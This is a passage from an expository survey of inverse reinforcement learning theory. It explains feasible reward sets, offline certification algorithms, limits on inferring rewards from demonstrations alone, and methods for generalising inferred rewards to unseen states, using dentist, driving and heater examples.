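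A reward in the inner set is certainly compatible with the expert's behaviour, and one outside the outer set is certainly incompatible. The data don't determine whether a reward in the outer set but not the inner one is compatible. The table shows three explanations of the patient's behaviour. All three assign a reward of 5 to a healthy year and 2 to a year of toothache.

| Explanation | Reward for going | Reward for skipping | Total for going | Total for skipping, if healthy | Total for skipping, if toothache | Verdict |
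|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She likes check-ups | 0 | −1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | Compatible |
| She puts up with check-ups for her teeth | −1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | Undecided |
| She would much rather skip | −1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 | Incompatible |

The new definition is essential here because, under the old one, the learner would also have to allow for every action the expert might take in an unseen state. Lazzati and colleagues show that if at least one state is missing from the data at each time step, the inner set under the old definition contains only trivial rewards. After the first step, these rewards are equal for all of the expert's actions at a given time and no higher for any other action.

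### Testing a proposed reward

Both sets contain infinitely many rewards, so an algorithm can't list them. Lazzati and colleagues' two algorithms instead test any reward the user proposes.

IRLO, the simpler algorithm, estimates the probabilities of recorded transitions by counting and treats the estimates as exact. It then works backwards from the last step to compute the highest and lowest total reward each action could have. For the highest total, it assumes that unrecorded actions lead to the best possible state, and for the lowest, to the worst. For 20-step trips in the city, this takes roughly 60 million basic operations, which is little work for a computer.

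Treating the counts as exact can lead to wrong conclusions. If the chance of toothache after skipping is q, skipping is worth 5 − 3q under our guess, so the guess explains the patient's behaviour when q is at least one third. Suppose other patients' records show that 6 out of 10 who skipped got toothache. IRLO then sets q to 0.6 and classifies the guess as compatible. But a 95% confidence interval for q runs from 0.26 to 0.88, which includes values below one third, so the guess may be incompatible.

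PIRLO, the pessimistic version, considers all dynamics within some margin of the counts. It accepts a reward as compatible only if the expert's action, at its worst, is still as good as every alternative at its best. It rejects a reward only if some alternative, at its worst, is better than the expert's action at its best. With 6 cases of toothache out of 10, our guess would be undecided. With 12 out of 20, the interval narrows to between 0.36 and 0.81, which would be enough to accept it. PIRLO's own margins are wider because they have to hold for every state and action at once. With high probability, all of PIRLO's acceptances and rejections are correct, however small the dataset, but a smaller dataset leaves more rewards undecided.

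The algorithms need enough demonstrations to include every state the expert visits. Once they do, adding more doesn't improve the guarantee.

The amount of behavioural data required grows with the number of state-action pairs they cover, the cube of the episode length and the inverse square of the permitted error. PIRLO's bound has an additional term that grows with the sixth power of the episode length, and also becomes larger when the behavioural data rarely include something the expert does. For 20-step episodes, the sixth power is 8,000 times the cube. Lazzati and colleagues don't prove a lower bound, so the problem may require less data than these bounds imply. They also suggest treating very rare pairs as if they were unrecorded, which reduces the data required but leaves more rewards undecided.

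They tried PIRLO on recordings of ten people driving on a simulated three-lane highway. They reduced 25 measurements of the traffic to 80 states, pooled everyone's trajectories as behavioural data, and tested three rewards against each driver in turn:

- A cloning reward, which gives positive values to the driver's own actions, was compatible with all ten drivers.
- A hand-written reward, which penalises changing lanes, having a car in front and having no free space on the right, was undecided for six drivers and incompatible with four.
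- The negative of the hand-written reward, which favours all the things it penalises, was incompatible with all ten.

PIRLO could therefore rule out an absurd reward, but the only one it could confirm was the cloning reward, which restates the driver's behaviour. That reward was in the inner sets only because Lazzati and colleagues removed some transitions that their guarantee doesn't cover. The reduction to 80 states also made the drivers' choices look more random, whereas the theory assumes an expert who always does the same thing in the same state.

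The four rejections are hard to interpret, because a reward is rejected whether it makes a driver's behaviour very slightly suboptimal or terrible. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) criticises the feasible set because all rewards outside it count as equally wrong, and proposes grading them instead. According to *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), learning the feasible set can also be inefficient in large state spaces, even when the environment has a linear structure.

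### When there are only demonstrations

Lazzati and colleagues prove a general result that explains why the cloning reward did well. If the learner's only data are demonstrations from an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, every reward function in the inner set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in that state.

The proof is short. Nobody has recorded where an untried action a leads, so it might lead to the best state of all. To be certainly compatible, a reward must make the expert's action at least as good even then:

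r(s,a) ≤ r(s,expert's action) + (average value of the states her action leads to) − (value of the best state)

The expert's action can't lead to anything better than the best state, so the last two terms sum to at most zero, which means r(s,a) ≤ r(s,expert's action).

This means that from the patient's records alone, we can certify only explanations in which she likes going to the dentist at least as much as skipping. We cannot certify or rule out the more natural explanation, that she puts up with check-ups for the sake of her teeth, however many years of records we have. The same is true of anyone who saves money or takes unpleasant medicine. Inferring a reward is useful largely because it can separate what someone enjoys from what they do for a later benefit, but we cannot certify any explanation of the second kind from demonstrations alone. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL in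 this setting comes close to behavioural cloning and shares its limitations.

A single extra transition can change this, even with no new data on the patient's choices. Once the learner knows that skipping, the option she rejected, leads to toothache, going is worth 4 and skipping 2 under our guess, so the guess becomes certainly compatible. Lazzati and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the learner knows where an untried action leads, and its next-state probabilities differ from those of the expert's action, then at least one reward function in the inner set gives a higher reward for the untried action than for the expert's.

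The expert's mistakes could also show the transition. A soft-optimal patient who valued going to a check-up at 4 and skipping it at 2 would skip about 12% of her check-ups, and her records would show what happened next. The negative result is therefore most severe for an expert who never makes a mistake.

### Matching behaviour is not recovering a reward

Lazzati and colleagues' negative result concerns which rewards a learner can confirm, so it is consistent with two other results about how well a learner can match the expert's behaviour. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee holds when the data consist only of the expert's trajectories, and the likelihood bound for Offline ML-IRL depends on the model's accuracy only along the expert's steps.

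For data from the expert alone, Zhao and colleagues measure error by comparing the expert's total reward under the estimated and true reward functions. Those totals don't include rewards for actions the expert never takes. Suppose we gave RLP the correct V and ζ for the patient. Since the data don't show her skipping the dentist, RLP would subtract its largest penalty from the reward for skipping and make it look worse than it is. An agent trained on this estimate would go to the dentist, as she does, and the measured error would be small even though the estimate was wrong about skipping.

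This matters when the environment changes. Suppose a new toothpaste keeps teeth healthy without check-ups. If the patient went only to protect her teeth, she will now stay at home, because skipping is worth 5 and going is worth 4. If she likes check-ups, she will keep going. Records from before the toothpaste fit both explanations, even if we know that skipping used to lead to toothache. Knowing the old dynamics lets us confirm that the natural explanation is possible, but doesn't rule out the other one.

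Metelli and colleagues avoid this problem by assumption. Their guarantee for reusing a reward in a new environment requires that every reward that fits the expert in the old environment also fits her in the new one. The toothpaste example violates this condition. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a reward learned from experts who share it but act under sufficiently different dynamics transfers to any dynamics, and that one expert can be enough if the dynamics change only slightly. Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the dynamics, but a learner with fixed data depends on the dataset already containing this variety.

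Whether covering the expert's states is enough therefore depends on the purpose. With sufficient recordings, it is enough for a robot that has to do the same job in the same place. But forecasting how people will respond to a new tax or treatment requires knowing how they value options they currently reject.

### Learning from several imperfect demonstrators

Demonstrations can narrow the set of possible rewards even if none of the demonstrators behaves optimally. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume a known limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible result. A reward stays in the set only if every demonstrator is within their limit under that reward.

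Suppose a dispatcher knows that a trainee's usual route is at most 2 points worse than the best one. This rules out any reward under which the route would be 5 points worse than the best one. The dispatcher can infer that the roads the trainee uses aren't too bad, but not which route is best.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the set. Kim and colleagues prove that it makes the set strictly smaller if the newcomer's limit is below

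(share of time the newcomer spends on state-action pairs nobody else visited) / (number of pairs the others visited)

If the existing data cover 52 turns and a new driver spends 30% of the time on other turns, the limit has to be below about 0.006. The rewards for all 3,000 turns in the city are scaled to add up to 1, so the average reward is about 0.0003. A demonstrator who is fairly good and goes somewhere new is therefore the most useful. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so demonstrators who don't meet it can also help.

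They also bound how badly the unobserved optimal policy could perform under any reward that remains in the set. One bound is small if the demonstrators' limits are small and some mixture of the demonstrators visits states and actions about as often as the optimal policy does. Another requires that, for every reward under which the optimal policy performs very badly, at least one demonstrator would exceed their limit. No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal, but the demonstrators must be varied and some limits must be almost exact, which is hard to achieve with real data. If someone sets a limit too low, the method can discard the true reward.

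Even perfect limits leave the set of rewards ambiguous, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour equally good, and no demonstrator can rule it out. Kim and colleagues add further rules to avoid selecting such a reward. Their approach still has an advantage in some cases over methods that choose a single reward by likelihood or by ranking the demonstrators. They construct datasets where their first bound is arbitrarily small, while a maximum-entropy method and a ranking method both keep choosing rewards under which the optimal policy looks clearly suboptimal.

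These proofs assume that the dynamics and each demonstrator's exact visit frequencies are known. Kim and colleagues call their framework "model-free", meaning that it doesn't need a probabilistic model of how people make mistakes. The additional demonstrators provide information about the reward, but the theory doesn't cover the case where nobody knows what happens after a skipped check-up. Kim and colleagues also developed an algorithm for fixed data in large environments, and their experiments in a gridworld and with language-model fine-tuning agreed with the theory.

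### How fast the error can fall

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also assume that the learner has access to the dynamics. Their learner uses the same principle as maximum causal entropy IRL and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Earlier results for such methods showed the excess error falling as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so reducing it tenfold took a hundred times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it falls as 1/n, so ten times as many are enough.

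When the dynamics are deterministic and the expert is soft-optimal for some weighting of the d features, the error after many demonstrations is about d/(2n), where n is the number of demonstrations. This is how much lower the log-probability of the expert's trajectories is, on average, under the fitted model than under the true one. For 10 features and 200 trips, the difference is about 0.025 for a whole trip. If no weighting describes the expert, the error converges at the same rate to that of the best weighting, which might be large.

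The theorem doesn't require the demonstrations to cover the state space, because its other assumptions make up for the missing coverage. With a road map and the features of every turn, the learner can work out the driver's choices at all 1,000 junctions from ten weights, so it only needs to learn those weights from her trips. If she also cared about something that isn't among the features, the predictions could be wrong.

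The result also covers the weights, but it counts an error in a weight only as far as the error changes behaviour. Suppose the only feature is whether a trip uses a toll road, and we have 2,000 trips. If the driver uses the toll road on half of them, the typical error in its weight is about 0.04. If she uses it on 1% of them, the typical error is about 0.22, five times as large, but the error as the theorem measures it is the same in both cases. If a feature were the same on every possible trip, we could not learn its weight from the data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour exclude this case by assumption.

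For deterministic dynamics, they prove that no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the weights. Random outcomes make the problem harder. The causal-entropy method and maximum likelihood agree with unlimited data, but they can differ with a finite sample because some trajectories are luckier than average under the dynamics. The causal-entropy method remains convex, so a search can't get stuck at a false optimum. Maximum likelihood might need fewer demonstrations, but it is no longer convex in general. Nobody knows whether any algorithm can be efficient in both data and computation, even for problems with few states.

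Behavioural cloning can learn just as fast. If the log-probabilities of the expert's actions depend on d features in a similarly simple way, a clone's error also falls in proportion to d/n, and cloning doesn't require knowing the dynamics. IRL therefore has a clear statistical advantage at matching behaviour in the same environment only when the reward is simpler to describe than the policy. For example, if a driver wants to get home quickly, one weight on travel time can explain a different turn at every junction.

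## Predicting rewards and actions in unseen states (from 2021)

If a single weight on travel time explains all of the driver's recorded turns, we can also use it to predict her turns at the 960 junctions she has never used. We need such predictions whenever we plan with an inferred reward. Suppose roadworks close her usual route, and she can get home either in 12 minutes on streets she knows or in 8 minutes through unseen junctions. To forecast her choice, a planner has to add up the rewards along both routes, so it needs a value for every turn, including those nobody has seen her take or refuse. If it uses 0 for the unseen turns and −1 for each minute on a familiar street, it assumes that she doesn't mind time spent on unfamiliar streets.

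Fixed data alone give no reason to prefer one prediction over another for an unseen state, so every such prediction depends on an assumption that links unseen states to recorded ones. Since 2021, researchers have worked out what several of these assumptions make possible.

### Smooth dynamics

In a continuous state space almost every state is unseen, because a car never returns to exactly the same position and speed. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, fill the gaps between recorded states by assuming that the transition probabilities change smoothly. The state s is a single number between −1 and 1. They write the dynamics as a weighted sum of products of fixed functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as sines and cosines:

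P(s′|s,a) = Σ Z_ij φ_i(s′) φ_j(s), summing over i and j

The functions are orthonormal, meaning the product of two different ones integrates to 0 over the interval and the square of each integrates to 1. This makes the weights Z_ij easy to estimate. The learner draws states uniformly at random, takes action a in each, and records the next state s′. It then averages φ_i(s′)φ_j(s) over the samples and doubles the result, because the uniform distribution on an interval of length 2 has density ½.

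If the dynamics are smooth, the weights on rapidly varying functions are small. The learner can therefore keep only the first k functions, and k² weights describe the transitions from infinitely many states. Dexter and colleagues prove that

(8k²/ε²) log(2k²/δ)

samples of each action are enough to bring the total error in every row of weights below 2ε with probability 1 − δ, as long as the omitted weights add up to at most ε in any row. With k = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 138,000 samples.

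The learner then looks for a reward that makes the expert's action best in every state, as in Ng and Russell's condition. Because there are infinitely many states, it checks only a grid of them and requires the expert's action to be better than the others by a clear margin at each point. If this margin changes slowly enough from state to state, it stays positive between the points. Linear programming finds a reward that meets these requirements, though it may not be the expert's own.

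In simulations with random polynomial dynamics, the failure rate fell with more samples, as the theory predicts. With γ = 0.7, the proof requires the absolute weights in each row to add up to less than 0.71, but Dexter and colleagues report a value of 1.45 for their test problem. The method may therefore work on more problems than the proof covers.

The guarantee covers gaps between samples, but not regions with no samples. It requires the expert's action in every state, and samples of every action from across the whole interval. If all the samples came from the left half, the fitted functions would still give predictions for the right half, but small errors could grow much larger there. Two polynomials of degree 4 that differ by at most 0.01 everywhere on the left half can differ by 5.8 at the right end of the interval. Smoothness is also a poor assumption at a kerb or a cliff edge, where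 a few centimetres change what happens next.

Adding dimensions greatly increases the work the method requires. A grid that needs 40 points for one number needs 40⁶, or about 4 billion, for six. Dexter and colleagues avoid this when the dynamics split into parts that don't influence each other. Six independent numbers would need only six grids with 240 points in total, and the learner could add up the rewards for the parts. But a car's next position depends on its speed, so position and speed belong to the same part.

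### Linear features and graded rewards

Another approach is to assume that known features capture everything relevant about a state and action. In a linear Markov decision process, the transition probabilities and the reward are weighted sums of d known features. An unseen junction is then a new combination of familiar features and adds no new unknowns, so we might hope that the amount of data needed depends on d and not on the number of states.

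*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* proves that the number of expert queries needed to estimate the feasible reward set must grow in proportion to the number of states, even if the learner can query the expert about any state and the expert always takes the same action there. The difficulty is learning the expert's policy. A learner that already knows the policy can estimate the set with a number of exploratory episodes that depends on d but not on the number of states.

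The paper therefore replaces the feasible set's yes-or-no test with a grade. The *non-compatibility* of a reward is

(best possible total under that reward) − (expert's total under that reward)

The feasible set contains exactly the rewards that score 0. In the paper's example, someone choosing between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup always takes the muffin.

| Candidate reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Non-compatibility |
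|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers cake | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Likes only soup | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Likes muffins and soup, hates cake | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The last three candidates are all outside the feasible set, but the grade shows that the second is nearly right and the third is badly wrong. However, the fourth gets the same grade as the second. If the shop runs out of muffins, the second correctly predicts that the customer will take the cake, while the fourth predicts the soup. We can't tell which prediction is right from data in which the customer only takes muffins.

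Grading helps mainly because the learner has to estimate only two totals for each reward. When the reward is linear in the features, the expert's total depends only on the average feature totals in the demonstrations. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, the learner needs H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² exploratory episodes, where H is the length of an episode and d is the number of features. For 10 features, 20-step trips, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 240,000 demonstrations and 416 million episodes, regardless of how many junctions the city has.

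A learner with fixed data can't run those episodes, and the best possible total may depend on transitions missing from the data. *Reward Compatibility* therefore computes the lowest and highest non-compatibility over all the dynamics that agree with the data. The explanation that the patient puts up with check-ups for the sake of her teeth has a non-compatibility of 1 if skipping them would leave her teeth healthy and 0 if it would lead to toothache. The explanation that she would much rather skip them has a non-compatibility between 1 and 4. The inner and outer sets could only classify the first explanation as undecided, while the bounds also show that it is off by at most 1.

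### When the expert follows a straight-line rule

Even with known dynamics, the learner still has to predict the expert's choices in unseen states. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, study an expert whose behaviour is so regular that a few observations can determine all the rest. In their setting, a standard model in control engineering, the next state is a linear function of the current state x and the action u, and the cost of each step is quadratic. The expert plans T steps ahead, takes the first planned action, and then plans again from the new state. The first action always has the form

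u = Mx + b

where M and b depend on the dynamics, the cost and T.

Suppose two objectives both reproduce the observed actions. Their rules agree at every observed state, and two linear rules that agree at two points also agree on the whole line through them. If they agree at three points that aren't on a line, they agree on the whole plane. Mathematicians call the line, plane or larger space generated in this way the affine hull of the points. Every objective that fits the data therefore predicts the same action everywhere on the affine hull of the observed states, however far from the data. Elsewhere, the error is at most

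(size of M − M_true) × (distance from the hull)

so it grows no faster than the distance. To turn this into a number, a user needs some independent limit on M_true, which the data don't determine outside the hull.

In one dimension, two different states are enough to predict every action. Let x be the number of degrees by which a room is warmer than 20°C, and let u be a heater setting that warms the room by u degrees, or cools it if u is negative. The next temperature is x′ = x + u. The occupant plans one step ahead to minimise the cost

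½Qx′² + qx′ + ½u² + ru

with three unknown numbers Q, q and r. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

u = −(Qx + q + r)/(1 + Q)

Suppose the occupant sets the heater to 1 when the room is at 20°C and to 0 when it is at 22°C. The rule must then be u = 1 − x/2, which predicts a setting of −4 at 30°C. We also learn that Q = 1 and q + r = −2, but not q and r separately. The occupant could want the room at 22°C (q = −2, r = 0), or want it at 20°C but like having the heater on (q = 0, r = −2). Observing them for years wouldn't help, because the rule contains only two numbers and the objective has three.

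This ambiguity matters once the dynamics change. If the heater loses half its power, so that x′ = x + u/2, the same calculation gives u = 0.8 − 0.4x for the occupant who wants 22°C and u = 1.6 − 0.4x for the one who likes the heater. At 20°C, the second now sets it twice as high as the first, because behaviour depends on q/2 + r rather than on q + r. Jin and colleagues guarantee predictions only for the same dynamics and planning horizon, and within those limits we could have fitted the straight line directly, without inferring an objective.

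Jin and colleagues tested how much an inferred objective helps predict actions when the planning horizon changes. They recorded eight actions of a simulated expert that planned 10 steps ahead, then predicted its actions in 1,000 unseen states when it planned only 4 or 2 steps ahead. Planning with the inferred objective gave average errors of 0.16 for 4 steps and 0.38 for 2, compared with 0.70 and 1.86 for a rule fitted directly to the actions. The objective clearly helped, but its predictions still had errors even though the observations were exact. The objective had three unknown numbers and the rule had only two, so several objectives fitted the actions equally well. When 5% noise was added to the recorded actions, the errors fell slightly, to 0.14 and 0.35, which suggests that the accuracy depended partly on which of these objectives the search found.

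The theorem assumes exact observations. If the two recorded heater settings were off by 0.1 in opposite directions, the prediction at 30°C would be off by 0.9. The straight-line rule also fails for a heater with a maximum power or a car that has to stay on the road, because such limits put bends in the line.

### Learning from other people's choices

No straight-line rule connects the junctions of a city, but other drivers have been to many of the ones our driver never visits. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine data from N soft-optimal agents who face the same dynamics but have different rewards. Herman and colleagues let all forest cells share one set of dynamics. Tran and colleagues instead let all agents share a few patterns of choice:

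log π_i(a|s) − log π_i(a₀|s) = Σ W_ij φ_j(s,a), summing over j from 1 to k

The left side is agent i's log-odds of choosing action a over an anchor action a₀. The k functions φ_j are the same for all agents, and each agent has its own k weights W_ij. The assumption is called "low rank" because a table of all the log-odds, with one row per agent, then has rank at most k.

Suppose k is 1, and a neighbour's log-odds of taking the motorway are 1 at one junction and 2 at another. Our driver has log-odds of 0.5 at the first junction and has never been to the second. Her log-odds must be half the neighbour's everywhere, so they are 1 at the second junction, where she would take the motorway 73% of the time.

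With more patterns, one neighbour isn't enough. Suppose drivers differ in how much they care about both speed and tolls, but everyone who passes the second junction cares only about speed. We then can't tell from their choices how someone who hates tolls would behave there, however many of these drivers we observe. At a minimum, the agents who visit each state must together vary in all k directions.

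Tran and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient c₀, the smallest possible value of

Σ d_is ‖Δ_is‖² / Σ ‖Δ_is‖², summing over agents i and states s

where d_is is the share of the data that comes from agent i in state s, and Δ_is is the error in that agent's log-odds there. The minimum is over all the errors that their estimator could plausibly make, given the low-rank assumption. If c₀ is positive, each of these errors would alter a prediction somewhere in the data. In their example with two agents and two states, one agent never visits one of the states, and c₀ is still at least 1/76. It would be 1/4 if the data covered all four combinations equally. The error bound is proportional to 1/c₀, so through this factor the gap makes the bound at most 19 times larger. With enough data, the learner can still recover the missing choices. This doesn't contradict the earlier proofs that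 partial data leave rewards undetermined, because those proofs make no assumption that agents resemble each other.

### Rewards from a few shared functions

Tran and colleagues obtain rewards with the same sequence of classification and regression as GenPQR. The regressions use every agent's recorded transitions, so data from other agents also show where turns unfamiliar to one agent lead. Because the step from log-probabilities to rewards is linear apart from a fixed offset, the learner can apply it once to each shared function and combine the results using each agent's weights. For 128 agents and k = 4 shared functions, this takes four regressions instead of 128.

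This shortcut relies on an approximation. The exact calculation uses log π_i(a|s), which equals the log-odds plus log π_i(a₀|s), and that second term isn't a weighted sum of the shared functions. In practice, Tran and colleagues leave it out. At junction A, where half the right turns lead to B, the exact reward for turning right was −2.30. Without the second term it is −1.99, as though B had a value of 0. When the anchor's reward is 0 in every state, as it was in that example, the approximation always returns the log-odds as the reward, regardless of the dynamics.

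The experiments avoid this extreme case by setting the average reward over all actions to 0 instead. In 12 comparisons, the exact version and the approximation each recovered rewards better in five, and two were too close to call. The approximation therefore did little harm in these tests, but the theoretical guarantees cover only the exact version.

The low-rank assumption is also an approximation. If each driver's reward is a mixture of speed and cost, the log-odds generally aren't the same kind of mixture, because planning is nonlinear. Researchers can at least test the assumption on observed behaviour, because it is about choices. When Tran and colleagues used too few shared functions, the results gradually got worse.

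### Testing the coverage condition

If the theory is right, losing data from certain agents should do more damage than losing the same amount from others. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations from selected states. In the treated states, they removed data from the agents who contributed most to one particular direction of variation. In matched control states, they removed the same number of observations without this targeting, and in placebo states they removed none.

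When the researchers refitted the model, the error in the targeted direction grew steadily with the amount of data deleted. The additional error relative to the controls was concentrated in that direction. This is good evidence that the variety of the agents mattered, not just the number of observations. The researchers could target the deletions because they had simulated the agents and knew their true log-odds. With real data, they would have to estimate the directions first.

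They also measured how well the method recovers rewards in states that an agent never visited but other agents did. The tests used three simulated environments: driving on a highway, collecting coloured objects in four connected rooms, and choosing recommended items from topics that users eventually tire of. The table shows the correlation between inferred and true rewards in those states for 128 agents. The clustering method sorts agents into four groups and infers one reward for each group.

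| Environment | Decisions per agent | Low-rank method | GenPQR for each agent separately | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
| Highway | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Four rooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommendations | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| Recommendations | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

With 500 decisions per agent, the low-rank method improved on separate GenPQR most in the recommendation task, where users' habits kept them out of many states. With 100 decisions, it improved most in the highway task, though simple clustering did about as well there with either amount of data. In the four-rooms task, the best correlation was 0.53, so the inferred rewards account for only about 28% of the variation in the true ones. All of these results are for states that at least one agent visited.

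To test predictions under new conditions, Tran and colleagues made each user's favourite topic appear less often among the recommendations, which pushed users into states missing from their own data. They measured the total reward from planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible. For each additional 10% of time that users spent in such states, the percentage fell by 17.6 points for GenPQR and by 17.1 for IQ-Learn, a method that fits Q-values directly. It didn't clearly change for the low-rank method (an estimated rise of 2.6 points, 95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3). They ran this test only on recommendations, partly because plausible changes to the other two environments didn't push agents far enough from their data. The test therefore shows that the method works in the kind of situation it was designed for, but doesn't measure how often that situation arises.

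The method's running time grew by a factor of only about 1.8 when the number of agents rose from 8 to 128. At 128 agents, it was 13 times faster than separate GenPQR on the highway, 6 times faster in the four rooms and 4 times faster on recommendations.

To forecast behaviour in a changed environment, the user still has to specify the new dynamics. A transport planner who wants to know how commuters will react to a closed train line must supply the journey times after the closure. Pooling also can't reveal a motive that only one agent has. If our driver is the only person in the city afraid of bridges, other people's choices at an unfamiliar bridge will give the wrong prediction for her.

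### Averaging over the rewards that fit

When no similar agents are available and no structural assumption seems safe, the learner can still choose among the rewards that fit the data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) divides existing approaches into three groups. Best-case methods plan with any one of these rewards. Worst-case methods pick the policy with the smallest maximum loss across them, and average-case methods pick the policy with the smallest average loss.

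Best-case, worst-case and average methods can make different choices. Suppose our driver's car must take either a motorway or a lane at an unseen fork, and three rewards fit her past behaviour. Under one, the motorway is better by 5, and under the other two it is worse by 4. A best-case method could choose either road. A worst-case method chooses the motorway, which can lose at most 4, while the lane could lose 5. The average method chooses the lane, because the motorway is worse by 1 on average.

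Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average as a compromise between optimism and caution. It is also easy to use. A policy's expected total is linear in the reward, so the policy with the smallest average loss is simply the best policy for the average reward, which they call the reward centroid. They prove that, up to rescaling, the centroid has a simple form:

- For an expert who always takes the best action, it is 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for every other action there.
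- For a soft-optimal expert who visits every state, it is log π(a|s).

Neither formula contains the dynamics, so the learner can compute the centroid from demonstrations alone. If each of the 40 junctions on our driver's routes appears on at least 1% of her trips, about 670 trips are enough to compute the first version exactly with 95% confidence.

In an unseen state, the algorithm for the first version gives every action a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions, which is the average if any one of them could be the expert's. Each of the three turns at an unseen junction gets ⅓. With γ = 0.9, driving through such junctions forever gives a total discounted reward of 3.3, compared with 10 for repeating the driver's recorded turns. After a diversion, an agent with this reward would head for familiar streets and resume the driver's old habits, but it would have no other reason to prefer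 a motorway to a lane on the way. The algorithm for soft-optimal experts instead gives every action in an unseen state the lowest reward it allows, although the proof doesn't cover this case. The predictions for unseen states therefore depend on which model of the expert we choose.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency to repeat old actions. An expert moved around a grid, and the learner then had to act in a copy with the arrow controls reversed. Planning with the centroid mostly reproduced the expert's button presses, even though they now moved the agent in the opposite direction. This was a mistake if the expert had been trying to reach a particular cell, but the demonstrations alone couldn't rule out that the expert preferred the button presses themselves.

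The average depends on how we weight the rewards. If we counted two slightly different versions of the first reward at the fork, the motorway would be better by 0.5 on average and the choice would switch. Many earlier methods give equal weight to every reward with entries between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen data. They therefore choose a set of rewards that gives every deterministic policy the same weight. But this is also a choice, since it makes a driver who circles the block forever as likely as one who goes home. The policies' weights can also become unequal when the dynamics change, which is when we most need the prediction. Lazzati and Metelli describe their weighting as a mathematical tool and don't claim that real experts' rewards follow it.

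The centroid is therefore a reasonable convention for a robot that has to act, but it isn't evidence about what a person wants. For the patient who never misses a check-up, it gives 1 for going and 0 for skipping, so it predicts that she will keep going when the new toothpaste makes check-ups unnecessary. It predicts the same for every patient with a perfect record, including those who went only for the sake of their teeth.
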